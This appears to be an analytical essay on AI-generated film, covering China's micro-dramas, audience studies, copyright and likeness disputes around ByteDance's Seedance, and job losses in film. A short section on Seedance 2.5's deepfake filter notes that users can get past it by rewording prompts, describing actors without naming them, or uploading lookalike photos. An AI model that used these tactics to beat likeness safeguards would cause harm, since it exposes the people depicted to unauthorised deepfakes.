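However, the word "slop" is not very good evidence about quality, and "passable" is more informative. Pulliam-Moore applies "slop" to anything produced by a process without direct artistic intent, no matter how polished it looks. Almost every generated film would meet that definition, but it fits Jia's short badly because he plainly intended something.

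### Who gets in, and who gets watched

In his most hopeful post, Reese argued that cheap tools would let in young and poor people whom Hollywood keeps out. The best evidence for this comes from China's micro-dramas, which are short serials made for phones. Xinhua's *China's AI short-drama boom* (2026) describes *Guixu*, a science fiction series made by one person with no formal film training. It cost about 200,000 yuan ($30,000) and reached 100 million views. Its 12 episodes of about eight minutes each run about as long as a feature film.

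Six people make *Armed into the Song Dynasty*, a series in which a modern military unit lands in medieval China. It has 1,000 episodes of under two minutes and more than 4 billion views. Its makers include a former ride-hailing driver and a delivery worker, and the lead planner, who is 54, taught himself AI video generation. They are much the sort of outsiders Reese had in mind, though not all are young. Still, $30,000 is a lot for someone with "no capital", and Xinhua, a state news agency, probably chose flattering cases.

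No Film School's *Seedance 2.0 Videos Continue to Break the Internet* objected that AI users might make nothing better than they could with a camera, a script and some friends. That is fair for a drama set in a kitchen but not for a medieval battlefield. Young people were also already getting into Hollywood without generative AI, which is more awkward for Reese because he had expected them to take up these tools first. Associated Press' *Meet the YouTubers remaking Hollywood* (2026) reported in June that some of the most promising new directors had learned to entertain audiences online, and pictured Kane Parsons at the premiere of *Backrooms*. One young director with this kind of background told Fortune (2026) that using generative AI "defeats the purpose entirely for me". Meanwhile, Martin Scorsese, who is in his eighties, has become an adviser to the AI company Black Forest Labs.

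He also left out that viewers become scarce when everyone can make a film. China released about 490,000 micro-dramas in the first nine months of 2026, more than 90% of them made with AI, according to People's Daily's *AI-made micro-dramas boom in China as industry turns to quality* (2026). That was about 15 times as many as in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose about twentyfold. One executive estimated that 0.5% became hits, which would be about 2,450 titles. If audiences have room for only a fixed number of hits a month, a new title's chance of becoming one is about a twentieth of what it was last year.

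A student columnist who agreed with Reese raised this problem in The Observer's *Seedance will spell the end of Hollywood* (2026). He hoped for an "Indie Renaissance" like that of the 1990s, but asked whether ambitious AI films would be lost among slop. With about 1,800 new titles a day in China alone, an unknown filmmaker needs either publicity, which costs money, or luck with an app's recommendations. ByteDance sells the tools to make AI dramas and also runs platforms that show them, so it could become a gatekeeper itself. The gatekeeper argument still holds, because an outsider is better off with one chance in 200 than with none, but a "young Chris Nolan" may make a fine film that hardly anyone sees.

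### What people say they want

Many audience members say they mind AI when researchers ask them directly. The data company Luminate asked Americans whether the use of AI would make them more or less interested in various kinds of entertainment. *How U.S. Audiences Feel About Gen AI in Entertainment Content* (Luminate, July 2026) found them "more wary than willing", though about a third were indifferent for most media.

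People aged 55 and over were the most negative. Those aged 13 to 17 were more interested than not in every kind of AI-assisted work, but those aged 18 to 24 were hostile, and the two groups were 58 points apart on films and television with AI-written scripts. One survey can't show whether today's teenagers will keep their views as they grow up, in which case resistance will fade, or turn against AI at about 18, perhaps because they start looking for work.

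Scientific American's *People Want AI To Help Artists, Not Be The Artist* describes a survey in which people named their favourite work of art and then imagined learning that AI had made it with no humans involved, not even real actors in films. More than 62% said they would like it less, 32% said their feelings wouldn't change and nearly 5% said they would like it more.

*Struggle Premium* (Sultana, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that 72.9% of 70 university students would pay more for human-made work. Evidence of effort, such as videos of the process or a record of the time spent, also improved the students' opinion of AI-made work. A filmmaker who used AI could therefore answer part of Peterson's objection by showing how much work the film took.

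Public hostility can also keep a film off the screen. Fast Company reported that the AI short *Thanksgiving Day* had won a festival prize that included a cinema release, apparently in the advertising slot before features at some AMC cinemas. Film fans protested online, and some called for boycotts. Within 24 hours, AMC said the idea had come from an advertising company.

### The same work under two labels

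In a labelling experiment, researchers give everyone the same work but tell only some of them that AI made it, so any difference between the groups should come from the label. Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans ran 16 of these experiments between March 2023 and June 2024, with 27,491 participants who read poems and short stories, most of them written by ChatGPT. The AI label lowered ratings by an average of 6.2%, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*.

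*People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes how researchers tried to remove this penalty. They varied the style and the characters, gave the software a name and a gender, and had people read about how capable machines are, but nothing worked reliably. Readers were just as harsh when they believed that a person had used AI as a tool, which is bad news for Reese's gifted filmmaker, who would be using it that way. But the penalty was only 6.2%, so if it carried over to film, audiences would still rate a tremendous film as very good.

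Lower ratings also need not mean lower sales. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *Would you read a story written by a machine?*, had GPT-4 write a story in the style of the author Jason Brown and gave the first half to more than 650 people. They told one group that AI had written it and the other that Brown had. The first group judged it more harshly on qualities such as authenticity and atmosphere. Participants could give up some of their pay or do a routine transcription task to read the rest, and the two groups were willing to give up the same amount of money and do the same amount of work. Yet almost 40% said afterwards that they would have paid less for a story by AI. The test slightly favours AI, because people halfway through a story want to know how it ends, while cinemagoers have to pay before the film starts.

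Crosby and McKenzie (2025), in *The reel deal?*, came closer to that decision. They showed 500 Americans AI-generated film pitches, each with a synopsis, a director, a cast and a running time, and told half of them that the pitches were AI-generated. The label made no clear difference to how much people expected to enjoy the films or how likely they were to watch them. However, the two economists acknowledge a limitation in *Generative AI use won’t stop films from winning an Oscar*: participants could assume that human directors and actors would make the films. Reese, by contrast, described a solo filmmaker who would work without most of those people.

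Labels also affect how people judge short videos. Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Human-made vs. AI-generated*, tested 618 users of short-video apps and found that an AI label made them think the creator had put in less effort. A "human-made" label had no effect compared with no label, presumably because people already assume that a human made the video.

A music experiment, *Is there a “mind” behind the music?*, may matter more for film. Listeners imagined a story about 57% of the time when they thought a human had composed the piece and 50% of the time when they thought AI had, regardless of who had actually composed it. If film audiences respond similarly, an AI label could make them less willing to look for meaning in a film. But these listeners had to invent a story, whereas a film gives its viewers one. The Reality Bending Lab has designed a more direct test, in which viewers, including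 media professionals, rate silent clips from human-made films, with each clip labelled as either AI-made or human-made.

### When nobody tells them

Viewers often don't learn how something was made. Robinson taunted his critics by claiming that streaming services were hiding their use of AI in "shows you are already watching and didn't know you were supposed to hate", The A.V. Club reported. In a milder, documented case, *Everything Everywhere All at Once* used Runway's AI to automate rotoscoping, the tracing of elements in live footage, and largely escaped criticism for it, according to Duke University. Rotoscoping is far from generating footage, so this case shows only that audiences accept AI help they don't notice.

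The largest study of unlabelled work uses still pictures. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed an online test in which people judged whether each of 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-made, was by a human or by AI, and then named their favourite. Of the 9,152 people in the main analysis, those with the lowest opinion of AI art still chose an AI-made favourite 47% of the time, only slightly below the 52% expected by chance. Of those who did, 80% believed that a human had made it. Among the people most positive about AI art, 60% chose an AI-made favourite.

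This is also some of the best evidence that "averaging machines" can produce work people love. Six of the ten pictures most often chosen as favourites were AI-made. The AI pictures came from people who make AI art, and the organiser had removed any with obvious defects, so the test compared good human work with skilled use of the tools. But readers of one blog are not the general public, and a picture that someone likes best of 50 may still fall well short of a great film.

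Chen and colleagues also found that people were 22 percentage points more likely to think a picture was human-made if it was their favourite, after controlling for the person and the picture. People may therefore credit humans with AI work they like, and conclude that AI makes only rubbish. This is a reason to be cautious when anyone claims never to have seen good AI art, but it does little to undermine Campbell, who knew the clips she was judging came from Seedance.

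### What they actually watch

*AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) found that labelled and unlabelled AI clips got similar engagement on TikTok. The two groups were different videos, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment, but it fits Abel and Johnson's finding that people who object to AI don't necessarily act on their objection. Cardoza's millions of YouTube viewers don't seem put off by AI either.

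The biggest viewing figures come from China, where Xinhua puts the audience for AI short dramas at 600 million or more. Live-action dramas still seem to earn far more per title, though. Xinhua cites a forecast of 40 billion yuan for the AI short-drama market in 2026, while the whole micro-drama market exceeded 100 billion yuan in 2025, as Chen reported in *China's micro-drama users surpass 800 million as market tops 100 billion yuan* (2026). AI dramas make up more than 90% of new titles, but if the total market has not shrunk, they would earn at most 40% of the revenue. An average AI title would then earn less than a tenth of what a live-action one does.

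That is a rough estimate, because the two figures may not cover the same things and older live-action dramas still earn money. But Xinhua also reports that premium AI dramas cost about a tenth as much as equivalent live-action ones, so lower earnings may cancel out most of the saving. Beijing Review's *The rise of AI-generated micro-dramas* (2026) reports that their makers are struggling with quality and profitability. Outside China, audience acceptance "remains a hurdle", according to Yicai Global's *AI Cuts Costs in USD6 Billion Overseas Short Drama Market* (2026).

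Phone serials are a poor guide to cinema, where people choose a single film, have often read about it and pay before they see it. The wide release of *Gods Don't Give Gifts* in January 2027 will be a better test of whether people will knowingly buy a ticket for an AI-generated film. Good sales would be strong evidence against Peterson's view, but poor sales would be harder to interpret, since people might stay away because of the AI, the reviews or a lack of interest in dystopian science fiction.

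## Whether copyright and likeness rules can hold it back

The studios and the actors' union answered the Cruise–Pitt clip mainly with legal threats. If the threats work, it may not matter much how good AI films get or whether audiences like them. But people tend to confuse three legal questions. The first is whether a company may train a video model on films without permission. The second is whether a particular clip unlawfully copies a character or a performer's likeness, meaning a recognisable face, body or voice. The third is whether someone who makes a film largely by prompting can own it.

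The clip that started the row doesn't fit the studios' complaint very well. It shows two men in black on an indistinct rooftop and no studio characters such as Spider-Man or Darth Vader, so a studio would struggle to say which of its characters Robinson had copied. Cruise and Pitt have a stronger complaint, but copyright doesn't protect a person's face. In the United States, people control the commercial use of their likeness mostly through state "right of publicity" laws. These laws vary but generally leave room for parody, and Robinson says he made his video as a joke.

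### Demands, promises and an agreement

SAG-AFTRA objected to the use of its members' faces and voices, while the studios wrote mostly about characters and training. Disney's lawyer David Singer accused ByteDance of a "virtual smash-and-grab", according to The Decoder's *Bytedance's Seedance 2.0 is so good at copying Disney characters*, and Disney also contended that ByteDance had trained the model on Disney films. Paramount sent a similar letter, and Netflix made its own accusation, Piracy Monitor (2026) reported. Sony wanted ByteDance to remove its works from the training data and build controls into the product, according to the European Commission's IP Helpdesk (2026). In March, US senators Peter Welch and Marsha Blackburn asked ByteDance to shut the model down entirely. *Welch, Blackburn, Urge ByteDance to Immediately Shut Down ‘Seedance 2.0’* (2026) reports that they called it a direct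 threat to American intellectual property.

ByteDance first promised to prevent the unauthorised use of intellectual property and likenesses "by users". The MPA, the studios' trade association, rejected that wording in a letter quoted by ArcaMax, writing that "it is ByteDance itself that trained its model" on the studios' works without consent, and that the company then released the service without guardrails. Guardrails here are mostly filters that block certain prompts, uploads or results.

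ByteDance added safeguards to Seedance 2.0 as it began selling the model outside China. By then, six studios had sent cease-and-desist letters, according to The Next Web's *ByteDance adds watermarking and IP guardrails to Seedance 2.0* (2026). *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* reports that the model now puts an invisible watermark in its videos, and that CapCut, ByteDance's editing app, rejects uploaded images that contain real faces or copyrighted characters. A watermark can help trace a clip after someone has posted it but doesn't stop anyone from making it.

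On 17 August 2026, the MPA and ByteDance signed a memorandum of understanding, the association's first formal agreement with an AI company, according to IIPLA. It covers Seedance and the image generator Seedream wherever ByteDance offers them, including in TikTok and CapCut. The Next Web's *ByteDance signs a copyright pact with Hollywood’s MPA* notes that neither side has explained what the guardrails are.

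Knapp (2026), in *MPA and ByteDance Introduce AI Guardrails to Protect Intellectual Property on TikTok*, described the memorandum as a framework for how the models "can pull from" existing films and television. Despite that wording, the memorandum probably isn't a licence. In a statement printed in PetaPixel's *ByteDance and Hollywood Reach Agreement Over AI Video IP Rights* (2026), MPA head Charles Rivkin spoke only of protecting creative content and fortifying guardrails. The films also belong to the studios, not to their trade association. As of early December, no studio appears to have sued ByteDance over Seedance or licensed characters to the company.

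Rivkin did not mention training data either, although training was central to the MPA's February complaint. Based on what the two sides have made public, ByteDance improved its filters for the studios but kept the model it had already trained.

### Who did the copying

The argument over "by users" matters because it affects what the studios have to prove. A company that copies a work is directly liable. If its customers do the copying, the studios have to show that the company is secondarily liable, meaning that it contributed to the infringement in a way that makes it responsible. In March, the US Supreme Court narrowed secondary liability for internet service providers. ByteDance would therefore be safer if its users were the infringers, and the MPA has good reason to insist that ByteDance infringed too.

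The AI company Midjourney is already trying to use this ruling to narrow a lawsuit brought by Disney, Warner Bros. and NBCUniversal. The studios reply that Midjourney is misreading the decision, which they say still allows claims against anyone who intentionally promotes infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. If the studios win, other companies whose tools produce recognisable characters, including ByteDance's competitors, will have reason to worry.

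Training raises a separate issue. American law permits some copying without permission as "fair use", but courts have not settled whether that covers training a video generator on feature films. ByteDance faces a lawsuit, though not from Hollywood, over claims that it wrongly scraped YouTube videos to train models such as MagicVideo, another of its video generators. In October, MediaPost's *ByteDance Must Face Suit Over Scraping* (2026) reported that the company must answer those claims, which means only that the case can go ahead.

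The suit counts against The Decoder's view in February that enforcing copyright against a Chinese company "may be nearly impossible". ByteDance also has a lot to lose in the United States, where it launched Seedance in the spring and was hiring for 100 positions, the Miami Herald reported. The Decoder's warning applies better to a developer with no American business, or to a model that people can download and run on their own computers, where nobody can impose a filter from outside.

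### What Seedance 2.5 refuses to make

The newer model, Seedance 2.5, seems stricter. According to WorldPing's *After Chaos Of Cruise Vs Pitt AI Deepfakes*, the trade publication Deadline reported in August on research that found the model "successfully blocking" attempts to copy Hollywood's intellectual property. Cruise and Pitt were among the examples. PlayGround.ru's *Seedance 2.5 начал блокировать создание дипфейков Круза и Питта* ("Seedance 2.5 has started blocking deepfakes of Cruise and Pitt") concluded that ByteDance had apparently kept its promise.

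The result is believable because a company that runs its model on its own servers can check the prompt, any uploaded faces and the finished video before the user sees it. But "successfully" could mean that the filter stopped every attempt or only most of them, and a determined user needs just one to get through. If the filter missed one attempt in a hundred, someone who tried a hundred wordings would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one forbidden clip. A test is also much easier to pass if people type the actors' names than if they describe the men without naming them or upload a photograph of a lookalike.

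The studios can tolerate some clips getting through. In February they faced a large number of clips from people who had done little more than type a famous name, and even an imperfect filter would stop most of those. But much depends on whether every seller applies the filter. The block on real faces in uploaded images was a feature of CapCut, and companies such as Higgsfield also sell access to Seedance 2.0.

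A strict filter also blocks people who have permission to use a real face. Neill Blomkamp based the characters in *Nightborne* on real actors, and Ash Koosha used his own face for Odysseus. A rule against all real faces would hinder such films unless the service could check consent. It would affect a filmmaker who invented the whole cast much less.

### Who owns a film made from prompts

A solo filmmaker who avoids other people's characters still needs exclusive rights to offer distributors, who normally pay for them. Those rights are worth little if anyone may lawfully copy the film.

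In January 2025, the US Copyright Office concluded in the copyrightability part of its *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* report that copyright requires a human author. It also concluded that, with the technology then available, prompts alone do not give a user enough control over the output to be its author. In its view, running a prompt repeatedly doesn't change that, because the user only gets more results to choose from. The Office had already refused to register an image that the artist, Jason Allen, said he had made using at least 624 prompts. Allen challenged the refusal in court in 2024.

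In March 2025, a federal appeals court in Washington confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that copyright requires a human author. The case was easy because Stephen Thaler had named his machine as the only author of a picture. The court did not have to decide how much a person must contribute when working with an AI system, the question that matters to people like Kavan Cardoza, who made *The Chronicle of Bones*.

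The Copyright Office does protect the human parts of a mixed work. They can include a person's own material that remains visible in the result, creative changes made afterwards, and the way the person selects and arranges generated pieces. For a solo film, that works out roughly as follows:

| Part of the film | Can the filmmaker own it in the US? |
|---|---|
| A screenplay the filmmaker wrote | Yes |
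| Music the filmmaker composed | Yes |
| The choice and order of several hundred clips | Probably, as an arrangement |
| A shot based on the filmmaker's own drawing or photograph | The parts of the original that remain recognisable |
| A shot generated from text alone | Probably not |

On this view, the makers of *Steelay* would not own a clip generated from text alone just because they had picked it from 36 candidates, but they could own the arrangement of the clips they kept. Copyright might protect the 3,000-word prompts behind *Hell Grind* as writing without giving anyone ownership of the pictures.

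So the reply that nobody can own an AI film is too strong. Someone who uploaded the whole film would be copying the script, the music and the editing, and the filmmaker could sue. But a rival might be free to use a ten-second shot of a generated dragon in an advertisement. That would worry a studio that hopes to sell the dragon as a toy more than it would worry a filmmaker who lives on YouTube views and sponsorship. Cardoza has copyrighted his script and characters, which he would be selling if a studio wanted to film his series.

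The rule gives filmmakers a reason to contribute more to the work themselves. ByteDance said at the launch of Seedance 2.5 that they can supply more reference material and edit a clip at a particular moment, and both could strengthen a claim to authorship. The rule also gives studios a reason to prefer films that combine generated footage with footage of real actors, since they would own the filmed parts outright.

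### Litigation, labour talks and an interested rival

Beeban Kidron, a British film director and member of the House of Lords, thought the two sides could reach a deal and that the alternative was a decade of litigation. They did reach an agreement in August, six months after the clip, but they may still face that litigation if the memorandum doesn't cover training.

TheWrap doubted in February that this dispute would end as the one over OpenAI's Sora had. After the studios complained about Sora, OpenAI backed down, and Disney agreed in December 2025 to invest $1 billion in the company and let Sora use characters such as Elsa from *Frozen*. With labour talks ahead, TheWrap thought the studios had more to gain by continuing to fight ByteDance. A person familiar with the studios' thinking called ByteDance "public enemy No. 1", but also credited performers and other talent with getting the studios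 to respond more forcefully.

The quick agreement is some evidence against TheWrap's forecast, but not against its account of the studios' motives. Disney's deal with OpenAI supports that account, since Disney was willing to let a video generator use its characters once it liked the terms. The studios were defending property that they can also choose to license, so film workers may not be able to rely on the studios' lawyers.

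Amit Jain, the chief executive of ByteDance's rival Luma, ruled out Disney using Seedance for a big film, but told the Miami Herald that studios might use Chinese models to try out ideas before production. He spoke before the August agreement, which should have eased copyright concerns a little but doesn't address the political ones. A group linked to the Chinese government hosted Seedance's American launch, and some studio executives will find that hard to overlook.

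### Films with nobody famous in them

Reese predicted a film as polished as a studio's but didn't say who would be in it. A filter that blocks Cruise and Pitt doesn't affect a film about four invented street thieves, or a new version of the *Odyssey*, which is too old for copyright. Most of the longer AI films so far have used invented or ancient characters. Cardoza says he can't afford Brad Pitt, but he doesn't need Pitt's face. He thinks AI-generated performers will probably match Pitt's acting one day, the Miami Herald reported.

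The rules do limit what Reese's solo filmmaker can do. Hollywood relies heavily on stars and on characters that audiences already know, and a person at a computer can't lawfully sell a new Spider-Man film, however good it looks. This gives studios and the most famous actors some protection, but camera operators get much less, because the rules don't stop anyone from generating an original film without a camera.

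Restrictions on training could have a larger effect. If courts or legislators required permission for every film in the training data, developers would have to pay for licences, train on other footage or retrain on less. Models might get worse for a while, or cost more to use. That would probably delay what Reese fears, but a company that could afford licences from the studios could still build a video generator. Studios also usually own the screenplays they commission. If one licensed the *Deadpool* scripts for training, copyright alone would not normally let Reese refuse.

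## "Over for us": jobs in film and television

The last two steps in Reese's argument are that studios will choose the cheaper option and that many people will lose their careers. Film workers could lose work or income to AI in three ways. Studios could make the same films with fewer people. Outsiders could make AI films that draw viewers away, leaving the studios with less money for their own. Or studios could keep hiring the same people but pay them less, because everyone knows an AI alternative exists.

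### Who would feel it first

Crews would probably shrink first in jobs that audiences never see. Harry Winer, who teaches generative filmmaking at New York University, told Newsday that AI can be "pretty effective" at coverage, the assessment of submitted screenplays, which young assistants have traditionally done. He also named line producers, budget managers and animators. An animator typically draws dozens of images for a scene, and AI can now fill in the rest from the first and last. Visual effects artists are just as exposed, since video generators already replace faces and backgrounds well. Background actors may lose work soon after, because audiences don't look closely at individual faces in a crowd. Stunt performers have a little longer if generated fights still need real movement to guide them, though one day's footage could be used for many films.

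If viewers leave for AI films made elsewhere and studios cancel films as a result, people in nearly every job will lose work, from drivers and caterers to stars.

Lower pay is the most likely threat to established writers. Reese said that AI would write a screenplay more cheaply than he would, but a studio could save money without filming the AI's version, as long as the draft was good enough to weaken the writer's bargaining position. In 2024 the website No Film School asked readers to choose between ten-page samples by a professional screenwriter and an AI, and the human won by less than 1%. The AI's pages had been revised by two human writers, but language models have improved a great deal since then, and a studio could also pay two people to revise a draft.

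### The jobs that had already gone

American film and video production employed 289,100 people at its peak in October 2022 and 185,200 in February 2026, the month of Reese's post, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Picture this* (2026). AI video does not explain the timing of the losses very well.

| February of | Production jobs | Change over the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 277,500 | |
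| 2023 | 235,400 | −15% |
| 2024 | 232,800 | −1% |
| 2025 | 197,300 | −15% |
| 2026 | 185,200 | −6% |

About 85% of the fall from the peak had happened by December 2024, before any generator could produce a clip like the Cruise–Pitt fight. The decline then slowed in the year when generators improved most. The last row is less certain than the others because February's figure is preliminary and January's was 15,000 higher.

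The peak was also unusually high. Production employed an average of about 244,000 people in 2019, so the streaming boom had recently added roughly 45,000 of the 104,000 lost jobs. Strikes, which the Bureau cites as a cause of the decline since 2023, cannot be the whole explanation, because production lost more than 50,000 jobs between October 2022 and January 2023, months before the writers went on strike.

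The decline has continued since the clip. Film and sound recording together had 337,400 jobs in March, 13,300 fewer than a year earlier, according to TheWrap's *Film and Sound Recording Industries Shed 1,100 Jobs in March* (2026). The two industries lost another 3,600 in June, according to Manfredi's *Film and Sound Recording Industries Shed 3,600 Jobs in June* (2026). National unemployment fell from 4.5% to 4.0% in the year to November, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), so a weak economy is not to blame.

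In *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class*, the economics writer Politano (2026) tried to work out how much AI had contributed to job losses in the arts. He found that film employment fell over the summer to its lowest level since the 2008 recession. He thought the clearest sign of AI's influence was that every digital branch of the arts was losing jobs while in-person entertainment was growing. This suggests that AI played a part, but the same pattern would appear if people were spending more time on social media. Politano lists social media, mergers and the move of production abroad among the causes that are hard to separate from AI.

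Much of the job loss comes from production leaving Los Angeles, and often the country. The number of cinema films made in Los Angeles County fell by 52% between 2019 and 2025. County analysts attributed more than three-quarters of that decline to lost market share, meaning that the films went elsewhere, according to Hall (2026), in *LA Film Industry Faces Crisis*. The county's film and television jobs averaged 92,454 in 2025, down 36.3% from their 2022 peak. Nationally, the share of major studio films' cast and crew working on films shot at least partly in the United States has dropped from 72% to 43%, according to a report commissioned by several Hollywood unions and described in the Labor Heritage Foundation's *Hollywood Unions Warn U.S. Film & TV Production Is On The Brink* (2026). The unions want help to keep production at home, so they have a reason to stress this cause. Still, films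 shot abroad also employ crews, so AI cannot explain the loss of jobs that moved there.

More job cuts are coming for reasons other than AI. Hall reports that Paramount Skydance's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery puts about 6,000 jobs at risk worldwide, and The Ankler's *Hollywood's $10B in Cuts Loom* (2026) reports that Disney and Netflix are also cutting costs and jobs. These cuts will make AI's share of the losses even harder to identify in 2027 than it is now.

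So AI probably did not cause most of the jobs crisis Reese was living through in February. But the same history supports his fifth step. Studios have moved productions thousands of miles for cheaper labour and tax incentives. If software can save them as much, little in their record suggests that they will refuse it for the sake of their crews.

### What studios disclose, and what they may not

The best-known disclosed use is in Netflix's Argentine science fiction series *The Eternaut*, which includes an AI-generated sequence of a collapsing building. Ted Sarandos, the company's co-chief executive, told investors that the show could not have afforded the sequence without AI. If so, using AI took no work from anyone on that show, because the sequence would not have been made otherwise. A production with a larger budget might have hired an effects house instead.

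In March 2026 Netflix announced it had bought InterPositive, an AI studio founded by the actor and director Ben Affleck, for a reported $600 million. Affleck said its model helps with missing shots, background replacements and incorrect lighting. Film-makers usually solve such problems by going back to the set or paying effects artists, so this purchase is better evidence than *The Eternaut* that a studio expects to do existing work with fewer people. Lionsgate has given the video-generation company Runway access to its catalogue. Alejandro Matamala Ortiz, a co-founder of Runway, told Newsday that several teams are using its tools to make entirely AI-generated features. The consulting firm McKinsey found that AI was making progress mostly before and after filming, including in routine tasks such as compiling prop lists.

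Joel Kuwahara, the former *Simpsons* animation producer who spoke of studios allowing Seedance "with a wink and a nod", thinks much more is going on. In a syndicated story in the Miami Herald, he called the arrangement "kind of like a 'don't ask, don't tell' kind of a thing". Politano suggests that a company might do this to avoid a public backlash and, more importantly, to protect its claim to copyright, which is weaker for generated material. A studio that lets freelancers use an unapproved tool also saves money and can still say that it never authorised anything.

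Kuwahara's account is therefore plausible, but he gave no numbers, and widespread use would not by itself show that anyone had lost work. An artist who finishes in half the time may get twice as many revisions, or the studio may decide it needs half as many artists.

### China's short dramas

Substitution has gone furthest in China's micro-drama business. In July 2026, Wallstreetcn's *成也 Seedance 2.0，败也 Seedance 2.0！AI漫剧行业已经没有了？* ("Made by Seedance 2.0, undone by Seedance 2.0! Is the AI comic-drama business already gone?") carried an interview with a founder who calls himself Jiangyou ("soy sauce"). His AI drama "factory" had shrunk to around 300 people, from about a thousand seven months earlier, when he was talking about hiring 3,000 or 4,000.

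Before Seedance 2.0, he said, about a dozen people needed a month to make one AI drama, and a thousand people made 80 to 100. Generators produced four seconds of video at a time, and each attempt took five to eight minutes, so even the best worker spent much of the day waiting. With Seedance 2.0, one person could run several 15-second generations at once and finish three or four dramas a month. The cost of a drama fell from about 150,000 yuan ($22,500) to 40,000–50,000 yuan, including less than 10,000 in wages.

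His figures imply that each worker became 30 to 50 times as productive, which is more than other accounts support. At the rate described in the TMTPost column, where a team of four or five made 80 episodes in five days, each person would finish about one drama a month. The married couple in the same column managed perhaps one and a half each. In a later TMTPost article, *AI短剧市场见顶，Seedance开始降价* ("The AI short-drama market has peaked and Seedance is cutting prices"), a producer called Li Li said her company's teams used to take about a month to make a drama and now take about three weeks. She did not give the size of the teams, so they may also have shrunk. Three or four dramas a month per person is best taken as the pace of a very fast operation with low standards. Even one a month per person would be a huge change from a dozen people making one between them.

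Jiangyou's claim that 180,000 dramas come out every month looks wrong. People's Daily counted 490,000 in the first nine months of 2026, which averages about 54,000 a month, less than a third of his figure. He may have been counting uploads differently or repeating a rumour. His general point still holds, because nobody can watch 54,000 dramas a month either. At his rate of production, 12,000 to 16,000 people could make every AI drama in the official count, compared with about 49,000 people if each made one a month.

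Jiangyou said live-action micro-dramas were as dead as they could be, with crews out of work and the studio complexes that local governments had built standing empty. He said a million yuan would pay for one chance at a hit with live action, or ten with AI. TMTPost gives a lower live-action cost of 400,000–500,000 yuan and puts an ordinary AI drama at 50,000–80,000, which is still a large saving. But "dead" is too strong. AI dramas make up most new titles but less than half of the revenue, according to a rough estimate from published forecasts. Jiangyou himself conceded that a few live-action companies still make money. Ordinary crews seem to have lost the most, because their work depended on the number of productions.

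The AI companies then ran into trouble too. Making ten times as many dramas gave a company an advantage until the others could do the same, and then they all had ten times as many competitors. Viewers had no more time to watch, and advertisers did not raise their budgets to match. Li Li's company has begun laying people off. In the first half of the year, workers in the business could get a rise by changing jobs. Now some take a pay cut to move, and others can't find a new job.

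Selling abroad has helped only briefly. One producer told TMTPost that her group had made five dramas for overseas viewers. Several drew 20 million to 30 million plays within two weeks, and another drew more than 40 million, but the five earned less than 200,000 yuan in total. Even if each had cost only 50,000 yuan to make, the group would have lost money.

Jiangyou estimated that at least 95% of the companies that had entered the business since October 2025 had closed, though nobody else has confirmed that figure. He blamed both oversupply and the government. He said state media had complained about identical AI faces, and the big video platforms responded by steering viewers back to live-action dramas. He saw this as an attempt to protect jobs and social stability. TMTPost also mentions tighter controls on lifelike AI dramas, so some of the AI firms' losses came from policy and do not show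 what the market would have done alone.

All three ways of losing work appear in this case. AI companies needed fewer people per drama, live-action crews lost productions to cheaper competitors, and people who stayed in AI drama began to accept lower pay. These changes came quickly, as Seedance 2.0 had been out for only about five months when Jiangyou gave his interview.

The process should be slower for feature films. Micro-drama companies can release many titles and rely on a few hits, so cheaper production makes a large difference to them. A Hollywood studio releases relatively few films, spends heavily on advertising each one, and has to persuade people to leave the house to see it. It cannot replace one $200 million film with a thousand cheap ones and hope that 2% succeed. The closest American equivalents to China's micro-dramas are low-budget genre films, animation for streaming, and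 American micro-dramas. Los Angeles County's analysts recommend training film workers for micro-dramas as an emerging sector, but that looks risky after what has happened in China.

### What the union contracts prevent

American writers and actors have contracts with rules on AI, which China's drama crews lacked. After their 2023 strike, the writers secured a rule that AI cannot count as a writer and that AI material cannot count as "source material", so an executive cannot give a writer an AI draft and use it to reduce the writer's credit or fee. According to The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract*, studios must also tell writers when they supply AI material, and cannot force them to use AI tools. The law firm DLA Piper (2023) describes only a right for the guild to challenge the use of writers' work to train AI, so Newsday goes too far in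 reporting that the deal stops such use.

The 2026 contract, which runs until May 2030, keeps those protections. It also requires companies to notify the Writers Guild in writing if they license members' work to train a commercial AI system that generates new material. The guild can then ask for a discussion, including about payment, but it has no veto or guaranteed share of the money.

The contract also sets minimum fees, which limit how far a studio can use AI to push pay down. For example, a studio must now pay a writer at least $57,500 to replace a whole screenplay on a high-budget film. The minimums most help writers near the bottom of the pay scale, and they don't help writers who aren't hired at all. A writer of successful superhero films presumably earns far more, so a studio could cut that writer's fee a lot before reaching the minimum.

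Actors have stronger terms. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, told The New York Times in February that no studio or streamer under the union's contracts could have made the Cruise–Pitt fight "without the specific, informed consent of those individuals". Talks on a new contract began that month, and members approved it with 91.4% in favour, according to Screen Daily.

The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) describes how the new agreement extends the rules on digital replicas, which are computer-made copies of real performers. A replica made from ordinary film footage now has the same protection as one made from a scan. When a producer uses a replica that the actor already had, the actor must receive at least a day performer's rate, plus residuals (payments for reuse) if a filmed performance would earn them.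 Producers need a business reason to ask to scan anyone, including a background actor, but they do not automatically have to disclose it. They also cannot use replicas to replace striking actors if the actors could have refused the work.

The agreement has separate terms for wholly invented AI actors, which it calls "Synthetics". According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan*, producers accept a principle "strongly favoring human performances". They say they do not intend to use a Synthetic in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film, even compared with a replica of a real actor. They must first notify the union and bargain with it. If they break these terms, an arbitrator can award more than the wages a human would have earned.

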